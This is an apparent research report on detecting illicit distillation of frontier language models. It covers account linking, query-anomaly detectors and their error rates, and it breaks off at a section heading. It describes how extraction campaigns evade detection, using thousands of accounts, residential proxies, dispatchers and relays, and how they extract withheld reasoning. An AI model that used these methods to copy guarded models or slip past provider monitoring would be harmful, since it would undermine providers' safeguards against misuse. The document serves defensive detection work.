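In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "legitimate and useful" but accuse six Chinese companies of a malicious form of it. The agencies object to the scale, the targeting and the extraction of "restricted proprietary functionalities", and they warn of a threat to American technological leadership. These objections are mostly commercial and strategic, and they would apply even if the student model were safe.

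Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* uses intent to decide what counts as an attack. It describes an attack as an attempt to reproduce frontier abilities in a rival model while breaking the terms of service and skipping the research that produced those abilities. Most people would judge a case the same way once they knew the facts, but logs don't record intent. A detector can only look for conduct that usually accompanies this intent, such as using false identities or trying to recover withheld reasoning.

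Critics question whether the providers have much of a moral claim. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to catch a distilled model* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves "distill humans", and that selling a model's output differs from selling its weights only by a delay of about four months. The post accepts that there is no practical difference, but objects to laboratories that break the terms of service and then present copied performance as a research achievement. The providers' legal claim may also be weak. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, predicts that a copyright suit by Anthropic would fail because the company probably owns no copyright in Claude's answers. A distiller could also plead fair use, as Anthropic has done to defend its own training on other people's books.

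The defences disadvantage people who copy nothing. O'Shei complains that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, since the reasoning is often the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation led Google to hide the reasoning of its Gemini models, which some prominent early research had used. A provider that hides reasoning to protect its market may make its product harder to supervise.

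Sources also disagree about how much copying improves a model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish this before they add restrictions. Wildeford, who takes the threat more seriously, concedes that the size of the effect is disputed, because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a laboratory's own training data and don't always improve the result. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues, however, that distillation helps China follow American companies more closely. It notes that Chinese security agencies already use models from DeepSeek and other developers, and fears that copied cyber abilities would help the state's hacking groups.

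A provider's definition of illicit distillation protects its revenue, as critics rightly point out, so whether traffic breaks the contract should be judged separately from whether the copied ability is dangerous. A company that secretly copies an old, weak model breaks the contract but gains little dangerous ability. Illicit copying is most likely to be dangerous when it targets the strongest models. The provider also has the most money at stake in those models, so its commercial motive doesn't show that the danger is invented.

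### A target definition

A team could define dangerous extraction as one operator's systematic, unauthorised collection of a guarded model's outputs, in a form and quantity suited to training another model. A guarded model here means one to which the provider has added special safeguards against biological, chemical or cyber misuse.

The quantity is the hardest part to set. Wang and Khilar trained small students on between 3,000 and 5,000 examples, while the smallest campaign in Anthropic's September report collected more than 400,000 exchanges. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than those campaigns collected, so the limit should be well below their totals. The figures in the table are starting points, which a provider could replace by distilling its own model into an open one with increasing amounts of data and finding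 where scores on hazardous tasks begin to rise. Lower limits catch more campaigns but also send more honest customers to review. This is an example of the trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping access easy that Toner (2026) described to the US Senate.

The limits have to apply to an operator's total traffic. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July 2026. That is an average of four prompts per user, which no sensible limit on single accounts would catch. Johnson also notes that OpenAI attributed the core of that campaign to people working for Moonshot without publishing technical evidence, so the definition should treat identifying the company responsible as a separate finding.

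| Part of the definition | Working rule |
|---|---|
| Ability | Count general reasoning, coding and agent work from a guarded model, whatever the topic. Give priority to exchanges that teach a biological, chemical or cyber skill directly. |
| Volume | Open a review at 10,000 related exchanges in 30 days, or at 1,000 if they teach a hazardous skill directly. Volume alone never proves extraction. |
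| Unit of analysis | Judge a stream of related requests across all the accounts that appear to share an operator. Do not label every customer of a relay because one stream qualifies. |
| Excluded uses | Leave out benchmark runs, training that the provider has permitted, bulk document work and ordinary coding agents. Send individual hazardous projects to the misuse team at any volume, even when they arrive through a relay. |
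| Evidence required | Require a sign that someone is preparing training data, such as bulk collection of reasoning, grading or repeated attempts at set tasks. Require separate evidence that the accounts belong together, and record why each innocent explanation fails. Name a company only on further evidence that connects it to the accounts. |

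## Linking accounts to one operator and separating its customers

A provider that wants to count an operator's total traffic first has to work out which accounts the operator controls. It can't leave this until after it has tested the requests, because a campaign spread over thousands of accounts leaves very little evidence in each one. Khilar models the problem simply. After an account has sent $v$ requests, a content monitor's evidence against it is roughly

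$$z \approx \epsilon\sqrt{v}$$

where $\epsilon$ is how much a campaign request differs on average from ordinary use, and $z$ counts standard deviations from what chance would produce. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1. One account that sends 90,000 campaign requests reaches a $z$ of 30, which is overwhelming. If the operator divides the same requests among 3,600 accounts, each sends 25 and reaches only 0.5, well within ordinary variation. A provider that knows the accounts belong together can pool their requests and get back to 30.

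*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested query monitoring on logs of real chatbot conversations. Each simulated extraction campaign used 50 accounts, each sending about 33 requests a week, as many as a typical user. Monitors that examined one account at a time detected the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. A test that looked for groups of accounts with similar unusual topics did much better on narrowly focused campaigns, but the groups it flagged contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so a provider would still have to find most of them some other way.

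### Signals that two accounts share an operator

| Signal | What the provider compares | An innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Card numbers, billing names, batches of virtual cards | One company pays for several teams |
| Network address | Addresses at sign-up, at login and on each request | Strangers share an office network, a VPN or a cloud host |
| Sign-up pattern | Time, device, phone number, form of the email address | A class opens its accounts on the same afternoon |
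| Timing | When requests start and finish on each account | A company spreads one queue of jobs over several keys |
| Prompt template | Long stretches of identical instructions | Many people use the same coding tool |
| Takeover | Which accounts get busier after a refusal or a ban | Honest software switches to a backup account |

Websites have used several of these signals against fake accounts for years. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes Ianus, a system that scores pairs of accounts when they register. It combines details the two accounts share, such as a phone number or a device, with oddities such as a late-night sign-up, a rare version of an operating system, or a location that doesn't fit the other details.

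*Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) links two accounts using only network addresses, if both accounts use the same one within a short time. Strangers seldom share an address, and those who do seldom visit the same site at the same time. The method can fail on holidays, when neighbours who share an address shop online at once. It is probably weaker for API traffic, since unrelated customers often run their software in the same data centre. An operator can also rent residential proxies, which route requests through home internet connections.

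A shared address is still useful when one of the accounts sharing it is already known to be bad. Anthropic traced the logins of the operator behind the orthopoxvirus relay to proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

### What shared software does to timing

Timing can link accounts that have no registration details in common. Suppose eight copies of a script share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next, and a piece of code called a dispatcher chooses the account each time. At most eight accounts are ever busy at once, and the number barely changes, because a copy that finishes on one account soon starts on another. The number of busy accounts among 40 unrelated customers would vary much more. Khilar measures the difference with the ratio

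$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

where $X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on account $i$ and $N$ is the total over all the accounts. Unrelated accounts give an $R$ of about 1. If each copy is busy a fraction $p$ of the time and the dispatcher picks randomly among $M$ accounts, $R$ is $(1-p)/(1-p/M)$. With copies that are busy 80% of the time and 40 accounts, that comes to about 0.2.

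Linking accounts by their activity works best when the provider already knows part of the pool, perhaps from a content alarm or a shared payment card. It can then rank every other account by how well its activity fits around that of the known ones. In a test with 703 accounts, Khilar started from eight known members of a 40-account pool whose dispatcher picked accounts at random. The ranking placed a random pool member above a random outsider 97% of the time.

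That figure still means that 3% of outsiders rank above the average member. Among 663 outsiders, that is about 20 accounts, and 28% of the accounts at the top of Khilar's ranking did not belong to the pool. Among 100,000 outsiders, 3% would be about 3,000 accounts. A large provider should therefore use the ranking to choose which accounts to investigate, not which to ban.

Khilar also examined three hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models. When Khilar added simulated pools to this traffic, ranking accounts from a known fifth of a pool's accounts worked about as well as before for four common types of dispatcher. Searching with no known accounts missed an added pool whose dispatcher used accounts in rotation, but it found a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. Random assignment would have given a standard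 deviation of about 14, so a program was almost certainly assigning requests to these accounts in turn.

There is no evidence that those 46 accounts were doing anything wrong, and Chutes may well permit this kind of sharing. In Khilar's experiments, the detector could not distinguish a legitimate company that spread its work over ten keys from a campaign. If such companies outnumber campaigns by ten to one, about nine in ten alarms based on timing alone will flag honest customers. Timing also fails to link accounts when a separate, steady client uses each one, because the record looks exactly like a set of unrelated batch jobs.

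Accounts can also be linked when one takes over another's work. In the same experiments, when the server refused a request because an account had reached its quota, another account in some pools started a request within 0.3 seconds far more often than usual. A provider can test for such takeovers by slowing a suspected group at random times and watching whether other accounts pick up the work. In simulations by Khilar, this caught every campaign that reassigned the slowed work. But the test also flagged honest teams with a backup system 82% to 98% of the time, and the full experiment took twelve weeks.

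### Combining the signals

Since each signal has innocent explanations, a provider needs a way to add them up. Suppose that for every pair of accounts with a common operator, there are 10,000 pairs without one. The prior odds are then 1 to 10,000. Each match multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the match occurs among pairs with a common operator than among other pairs. If two accounts have cards from the same batch (ratio 200), use the same network (20) and signed up in the same hour (50), the odds become

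$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 200 \times 20 \times 50 = 20$$

or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether two accounts share an operator, a match on one signal doesn't make a match on another more likely. Account merchants break that assumption. A merchant may register hundreds of accounts with one batch of cards, from one network, in one afternoon, and then sell them to several transfer stations. Two of those accounts would match on all three signals even if different operators bought them.

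The provider then has to ask how much each match adds to the ones before it. Say that 80% of pairs with a common operator share a network, compared with 4% of other pairs, which gives the ratio of 20. Among the other pairs whose cards already match, many came from one merchant, so perhaps 40% also share a network. The ratio falls to 80/40, or 2. Sign-up time might similarly match for 50% of pairs with a common operator and 1% of others, but for 25% of the others that already match on card and network. Its ratio also falls to 2. If the percentages for pairs with a common operator stay the same, the odds are

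$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 200 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.08$$

which is about 1 to 12, or a probability of 7%. If the merchant fully explains the second and third matches, they add nothing, and the odds are 1 to 50.

Another matching registration detail would help little, because the merchant probably caused that match too. Evidence from after the sale is more useful, because the merchant is unlikely to have made two accounts take turns under one dispatcher or send the same unusual template.

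The provider can estimate the ratios by measuring how often each signal matches within confirmed pools and how often it matches between customers it has verified as separate. However, the confirmed pools are a biased sample because the provider found them using these same signals. Operators that avoid shared cards will be missing from the sample, so the provider will probably overestimate how often pairs of accounts with a common operator share a card.

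### From pairs to clusters

The provider can draw the results as a graph, with accounts as points and sufficiently strong links as lines. Investigators group cryptocurrency addresses in a similar way. The simplest method assigns each group of connected accounts to one candidate operator, so if A links to B and B to C, all three are grouped together even if A and C share nothing.

A few false links can ruin this method. With 100,000 accounts, there are about 5 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links only one pair in a million would still create about 5,000 false links. A single false link between a transfer station's 2,000 accounts and a software company's 50 would merge them into one suspected operator.

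*Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks* (2016) shows that grouping accounts by operator depends heavily on the threshold for linking two accounts. The researchers used a classifier to estimate whether pairs of Twitter accounts belonged to the same person. A threshold of zero linked every account to every other. They also measured how often two accounts linked to a third were linked to each other, as they always should be if the links are correct. This measure was fairly stable over a wide range of thresholds and rose once the threshold passed about 0.85, which suggested clusters of very similar profiles. The graph of linked accounts also contained one large but loosely connected component.

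A loosely connected group of accounts may belong to several operators, with only a few weak links between them. According to *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, the fake-account detector Ianus looks for dense groups because fake accounts share many registration details, while real accounts share few. A provider could similarly add an account to a cluster only if it links to several members through signals with different causes.

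Providers can also use the content of chats to add accounts to a cluster. In Khilar's chat logs, a provider that knew 30% of a campaign's accounts could recover 96% to 100% of them by looking for accounts whose topics departed from normal use in the same direction. Khilar assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign and chose the threshold with hindsight, so a real provider should expect to do worse.

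### What exposed the disclosed campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together sent more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax sent more than 13 million, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000.

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but its accounts showed typical signs of a single operator. They shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. They also sent traffic in identical patterns, from which Anthropic inferred that the operator was balancing the load across them. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic linked those accounts through request metadata, which also helped to identify the company, though naming a company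 takes more evidence than linking accounts.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch could help link accounts to one operator, but it is weak evidence because many honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

Alibaba's campaign was much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes a letter to US senators and White House officials, in which Anthropic counted nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July through two main pools of accounts. The first pool contained nearly 5,000 accounts, but Anthropic gives no size for the second, so it is unclear how the pools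 relate to the nearly 25,000 accounts in the letter.

The accounts in the first pool used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which would have weakened most of the registration signals. But they still sent Alibaba's standard prompt with every request. Khilar concludes that this prompt linked the accounts, although Anthropic describes the prompt in its report without saying how investigators first connected them. A fixed prompt is a strong signal in such cases because it stays the same when the operator replaces the cards, IP addresses and emails.

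When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The NSA, CISA and FBI also report that Chinese companies switch automatically between access routes when a provider blocks one. Banning accounts one by one therefore achieves little. Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy activity to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation. OpenAI now also bans whole networks, amounting to thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

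### A link to a reseller is not a link to an extractor

Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic takes this as a sign that different organisations often use the same proxy services. A provider that had clustered those accounts perfectly would have found the pool's operator, but would have been wrong to attribute all of the pool's traffic to Alibaba. Traffic was even harder to separate in the network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February, because it mixed extraction with requests from unrelated customers.

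Even the pool may not belong to a single reseller. For *The Many Faces of Link Fraud* (2017), researchers set up decoy social media accounts and obtained fake followers for them from several sellers. Four of the sellers delivered largely the same followers, with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.7. The paper suggests that the sellers either shared accounts willingly or drew on the same leaked or hijacked ones. Transfer stations could overlap for the same reasons, because they too use stolen credentials. If two of them hold the same stolen API key, that key will join their pools in the graph even if no single operator controls both.

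The provider therefore has to determine who controls an account and, separately, whose requests it carries. The evidence of control is mostly about registration and dispatch. Identifying whose requests the account carries depends more on their content.

### Grouping a pool's requests by end customer

Session continuity is the best place to start. Most software, including coding agents, resends the conversation so far with each new request, so the fifth request contains the first four and their answers. A provider can compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the conversation at each request and look for a later request that begins with the same text. The provider can then reassemble the conversation and link the accounts that carried it, even if the dispatcher sent every turn through a different account.

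The method finds nothing when each request stands alone, as in most bulk collection. It also fails if the intermediary rewrites or shortens the history. Exact matching may be impossible if a zero data retention contract prevents the provider from storing the text or a fingerprint of it.

The next step is to decide which sessions come from the same customer. The same arithmetic applies, but the prior odds are much higher inside a pool. If a relay has 15 equally active customers, the odds that two random sessions share a customer are 1 to 14, and one match with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises them to more than 3 to 1. With 1,000 customers, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same match raises them only to about 1 to 20.

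Some of the available matches are much more informative than others:

- **Templates.** A long instruction that appears nowhere else suggests one customer. The standard instructions of a popular coding tool suggest almost nothing, and if the reseller adds its own text to every request, all of its customers will appear to match.
- **Tools.** A request from a coding agent often lists the tools the model may use and includes file paths or project names. The list usually identifies only the software, but a private project name can tie sessions together for weeks.
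- **Language and working hours.** These can separate a customer in Moscow from one in Shanghai. They are little use for a transfer station whose customers all write Chinese and work in the same time zone, and an automated job may run at any hour.

In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic's investigators separated one customer's work from the rest of a relay account's traffic. Anthropic doesn't explain how they did it, and an investigation by hand is very different from sorting millions of requests automatically. Khilar suggests that an account carrying many people's sessions may be less coherent than one person's account, but did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

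Grouping can fail by merging customers or by splitting one. Merging an extractor with other customers dilutes its traffic and may bring suspicion on others who used the same reseller. Splitting can hide the extractor. Under the review limit of 10,000 related exchanges in 30 days, a customer with 40,000 exchanges would escape review if the provider split them into eight equal groups. It is therefore safer to apply the limit to the largest plausible grouping and use the smaller groups to decide whom to act against. Customer labels from the intermediary would replace much of this guesswork, but a transfer station has little reason to supply them.

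Grouping sessions by apparent customer is most misleading when the extractor is itself an intermediary. The sessions that Xiaomi replayed to Claude came from hundreds of its own users, in at least a dozen languages. Sorting them by language, project and writing style would have produced hundreds of small customers, all of them real people apparently doing ordinary work, and would not have identified Xiaomi as the extractor.

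The requests that such a company adds to recover Claude's hidden reasoning are a better way to link its accounts. Anthropic returns a reference in place of that reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and submitted them in new sessions. The provider can look up the session in which it issued each reference, so a reference submitted from a different account links the two accounts, even if the original requests came from unrelated people on different continents.

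## Testing one account's queries against ordinary use

A provider that has sorted its traffic by account, or by the customer behind each account, can test whether one sender's queries look like ordinary use. It has to test them as a sequence, because a single query reveals very little. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* scored individual text queries from four published extraction methods using DATE, a program that looks for unusual text. Given one extraction query and one ordinary query, DATE rated the extraction query as more unusual 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Another method, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of ordinary ones, did so 70.1% of the time. The extraction methods draw on Wikipedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions, all of which honest customers also send.

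### The first detectors

The early detectors protected image classifiers, which label a picture as, for example, a digit or a type of road sign. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) considered someone copying a model who has only a few real images and makes thousands more by altering those in small steps. Each altered image looks harmless, but if the steps are all the same size, many images will lie at nearly the same distance from an earlier one, which seldom happens with an honest user's pictures.

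PRADA checks these distances. When an account sends an image $x_i$ and the classifier assigns it to class $c$, PRADA computes

$$d_i = \min_{x \in G_c} \lVert x_i - x \rVert$$

where $G_c$ is a stored set of the account's earlier images in that class. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard check of whether numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve):

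$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest distance, $\bar{d}$ is the average distance, and the constants $a_i$ reflect how sorted values from a bell curve would be spaced. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they bunch around a few values. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold, which the provider sets by running the test on innocent traffic.

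The theoretical reason for expecting a normal distribution is fairly loose. The distance between two random points in a box is nearly normally distributed, but PRADA uses the distance from each image to the nearest earlier one, and real images are not random points. The method therefore relies on the researchers' tests, where the distances in honest users' queries were close to normally distributed.

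On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms and caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. Both attacks began with 100 real images, so PRADA caught them within 30 altered ones. It did worse on road signs. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, it missed one attack whose altered images happened to be spaced like real ones. A stricter threshold caught that attack but also produced many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car, which sends closely related queries because it photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

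A second approach counts near-duplicates. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had used the history of an account's queries against a different attack, in which someone keeps altering an image until the classifier mislabels it. Wagner, with Zhanyuan Zhang and Yizheng Chen, then applied a similar idea to extraction in SEAT (2021). As *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains, SEAT trains a similarity encoder, a network $f$ that turns each image into a list of numbers. Altered copies of one image should receive similar lists. SEAT then counts the pairs of queries that lie closer together than some cutoff $\varepsilon$:

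$$S = \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert < \varepsilon\right]$$

The test counts the pairs of queries within the cutoff and raises an alarm if an account has too many. The limit has to account for how many queries the account sent, because a heavy user will have many more similar pairs than a light user with equally varied queries. An account with 100 queries has 4,950 pairs, while one with 1,000 queries has 499,500.

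In its original tests, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts across 13 sets of images. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Needing more accounts is a useful deterrent if accounts are hard to get, but it would matter much less to a transfer station that buys them in bulk.

PRADA and SEAT compare an account's queries with one another, while *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compares them with ordinary queries. Its detector, VarDetect, trains an encoder that reduces each image to 32 numbers. The encoder learns to place the classifier's own training images in one region of the resulting space and noisy copies of them in another, so the provider needs no examples of real attacks. VarDetect keeps each account's latest 100 queries and measures how far they are as a group from the training images, using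 the maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of the difference between two samples. It raises an alarm when this distance passes a threshold.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and road signs. The attackers sent random noise, altered images or photographs of unrelated things. A threshold of 0.5 caught all three kinds of attack on all three classifiers and flagged none of the honest users, including some who sent kinds of images that the classifier had not been trained on. At 1.0, VarDetect missed attacks that used unrelated photographs on two of the classifiers, and at 0.25 it flagged honest users with unfamiliar images on two of them. A provider without examples of real attacks would find it hard to know which thresholds would work.

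An alarm can also come too late to prevent copying. When VarDetect blocked an attacker who sent unrelated photographs to the road-sign classifier, the copy's accuracy was 7%, compared with 94% without blocking. But an attacker who sent altered images to the clothing classifier still built a copy with 76% accuracy, compared with 85% without blocking.

### Where their assumptions fail

All three detectors assume that each account belongs to one person. Pal and colleagues state this, and Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough accounts could get past PRADA. Resale breaks the assumption because one extractor can use many accounts and one account can serve many customers. Pal and colleagues tested accounts that mixed extraction with ordinary queries, and they note that this test also covers accounts shared by honest and dishonest people. With the threshold at 0.25, VarDetect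 caught attackers whose extraction queries made up 15% of the account's traffic, with one exception. They also report results at 5% for the clothing classifier, where VarDetect missed all of the attackers.

The detectors also work best on artificial queries. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) retested PRADA and SEAT on four image classifiers, using batches of 500 queries. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the classifiers and attacks.

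| Queries in the batch | Flagged by PRADA | Flagged by SEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Real images altered in small steps | 97–100% | 69–91% |
| Real images from other collections | 0–39% | 0–65% |
| Images generated by a model | 1–34% | 75–90% |
| Innocent queries | 1–36% | 0–4% |

PRADA still detected the attacks it was designed for very well, but it mostly missed the others. Its false positive rate was highest, at 36%, on a classifier of everyday objects. There it flagged 28% and 39% of the two attacks that used real images, so an alarm was almost no help in telling whether an account was copying the model. *D-ADD* (2025) likewise finds PRADA unsuitable for attacks that use natural images from other datasets, because the distances between their queries look much like those between honest queries.

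Yao and colleagues were promoting their own detector, and one of their comparisons is unfair to PRADA. They report that PRADA detected nothing in batches of 50 queries, but PRADA does not begin testing until an account has sent more than 100. The results for 500 queries are more informative and match the explanation in *D-ADD*.

The move from images to text is a bigger change. An image classifier has a defined subject, so a provider can tell that a photograph of a dog is an unusual query for a model that reads road signs, but a general language model has no defined subject. Text also has no close equivalent to altering an image by a fixed amount, and a copier can instead take thousands of real questions from a public dataset.

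In June 2026, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reported tests of PRADA and SEAT on text, using their original scoring rules. PRADA flagged 51.6% of innocent streams and 49.0% of attacking ones. SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%, respectively. At these rates, PRADA would flag 49 of the campaign's 100 accounts and about 5,100 innocent ones in the earlier example of 10,000 accounts. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be extractors, which is slightly worse than picking accounts at random. SEAT would flag 15 of the campaign's accounts and about 1,400 innocent ones, which is only slightly better than random.

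The researchers conclude that distances between texts fit PRADA's bell curve poorly, and that SEAT's similar pairs depend on visual features that text lacks. People often reword a prompt several times or paste new material under the same instruction, which probably contributes to the false alarms.

Much of the innocent text in this test came from public datasets, such as film reviews and news articles, so a provider's own false positive rates could be quite different. The researchers were also presenting a competing detector. Even so, both original methods flagged innocent and attacking streams at almost the same rate, so changing the threshold alone is unlikely to fix either one, though versions adapted to batches of text did better. The test did not include VarDetect, but its central idea has lasted better, since the researchers' own detector also compares queries with ordinary ones and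 uses the same measure of difference.

### Signals in language-model traffic

Anthropic describes signs of distillation that are easier to recognise than unusual distances. They include a large volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content especially valuable for training a model. Anthropic also looks for requests to write out reasoning. It does not publish thresholds or error rates for the individual signals, so outsiders cannot tell how well each works.

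Repetition is the simplest signal to measure. A provider can split each prompt into overlapping runs of five words and calculate what share of the different runs in two prompts appear in both. Suppose two prompts of 250 words share their first 200 words and nothing else. Each has 246 runs, and 196 of the 296 different runs across the two prompts appear in both, so their similarity is 66%. This method works well for a fixed template but poorly for reworded versions of one, which share few exact runs. For those, the provider can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

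High repetition is often only a sign that software wrote the prompts, as in bulk document processing. The part that changes from prompt to prompt is usually more informative, because someone collecting general training data may attach the same instruction to problems in algebra, chemistry and programming.

Repetition and topic concentration can therefore give conflicting results. Alibaba's campaign repeated one instruction across many kinds of difficult work, so a repetition test would probably catch it more easily than a topic test. A topic test would probably be better at catching a campaign that asked about one narrow skill in thousands of different ways. A provider that required both signals before opening a review could miss both campaigns, so it should score each signal separately.

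Requests to write out reasoning are closer to the purpose of extraction. In one technique that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, prompts gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it step by step. Few customers need this. A teacher might want worked solutions for an answer key, but would seldom want tens of thousands across unrelated subjects.

Ordinary requests for a model's reasoning are hard to interpret, even when one account makes many of them. Suppose 5% of all requests ask for full reasoning, and one account asks for it in 180 of its 200 requests. If each request were an independent choice, we would expect about ten, and chance could not plausibly explain 180. But a developer who wrote "explain your reasoning" into an application's instructions would send it with every request. The 180 requests could therefore reflect a single choice,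 so the provider should check how many honest *accounts* behave this way. If one in 20 does, the pattern is weak evidence of extraction on its own.

### Measuring topic concentration

Entropy gives a single number for how widely an account's requests spread over different topics. The provider first sorts requests into topics, either with a classifier or by grouping similar embeddings. If a fraction $p_k$ of the requests falls in topic $k$, the entropy in bits is

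$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

An account that sends everything in one topic has an entropy of 0. If its requests are spread equally over 20 topics, each $p_k$ is 0.05 and the entropy is $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. Now suppose an extraction stream has 90% of its requests in one topic and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19. Its entropy is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{19} \approx 0.14 + 0.76 \approx 0.89$$

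The gap between 4.32 and 0.89 is large, but it is between the stream and a whole population's traffic. Individual customers' queries cover a much narrower range. A programmer who uses a model only for work, or a company with one application, could easily score below 0.89.

Small accounts also score low by chance. If an account sends 25 requests and picks each topic at random from the same 20, its measured entropy will average only about 3.7 bits, because 25 requests cannot spread evenly over 20 topics. A provider should therefore compare accounts of similar size, or it will mistake accounts that send few requests for accounts that cover few topics.

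When Khilar applied topic concentration to the suspicious groups that another test had picked out, it caught no campaigns at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger test also raised false alarms on innocent concentration. In simulations where honest teams ran a standard maths benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts, it raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

Mixing an extraction stream with other people's requests makes the entropy signal far weaker. Suppose the stream supplies 10% of a traffic window and the remaining 90% is spread evenly over the 20 topics. The extractor's main topic then has a share of

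$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.135$$

or 13.5%, and each of the others has about 4.55%. The entropy of the whole window is 4.25 bits, almost the same as the 4.32 bits of ordinary traffic.

In a window of many thousands of requests, random sampling would rarely cause even that small a drop, but a change in ordinary demand could. If a homework deadline raised one topic from 5% to 13.5% of requests and the others shrank equally, the entropy would again be 4.25. It would be the same whether the topic that grew was cookery or virology, because entropy depends only on the topics' shares. A test for pooled traffic has to compare the full query distribution with past traffic, using a threshold that allows for how much ordinary use changes from week to week.

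## Finding a small extraction stream in pooled traffic

When a provider can't separate the customers behind a reseller's accounts, it can still test whether their combined traffic looks like ordinary use. This is difficult because an extraction campaign may supply only a small share of that traffic. In June 2026, Shuze Liu, Qianwen Guo and Yushun Dong proposed a test for this situation in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Their test compares the full distribution of queries in a traffic window with that of ordinary traffic, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect had applied to images.

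### How the test works

The test turns each query into an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. A function called a kernel then scores the similarity of two embeddings $x$ and $y$:

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical queries score 1, and the score falls with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. The researchers average four kernels so that the result depends less on any single bandwidth. The four bandwidths are half, one, two and four times a typical distance derived from ordinary queries.

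Let $X$ be a batch of $m$ ordinary queries and $Y$ a traffic window of $n$ queries. The squared MMD between them is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between two different queries in the ordinary batch, and the second is the same average for the window. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a query from the batch and a query from the window. If the batch and the window come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the total is close to zero. For example, averages of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48 give a total of $0.50 + 0.52 - 0.96 = 0.06$.

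Two batches of ordinary queries also differ a little by chance, so the provider has to learn how large a difference is normal. The full procedure needs no examples of extraction:

1. Collect past queries from ordinary customers and set a fifth of them aside.
2. Convert every query to an embedding with the same encoder.
3. Draw two random batches from the other four-fifths, each as large as a traffic window, and calculate the squared MMD between them. Repeat this 1,000 times.
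4. Take the 95th percentile of the 1,000 results as the threshold.
5. When a new window arrives, compare it with 20 random batches of ordinary queries and average the results.
6. Flag the window if the average exceeds the threshold.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on windows drawn from the fifth set aside, to measure the false positive rate.

A flag applies to the whole window. It doesn't identify the requests or accounts that caused it.

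### Results on fourteen pairs of query sets

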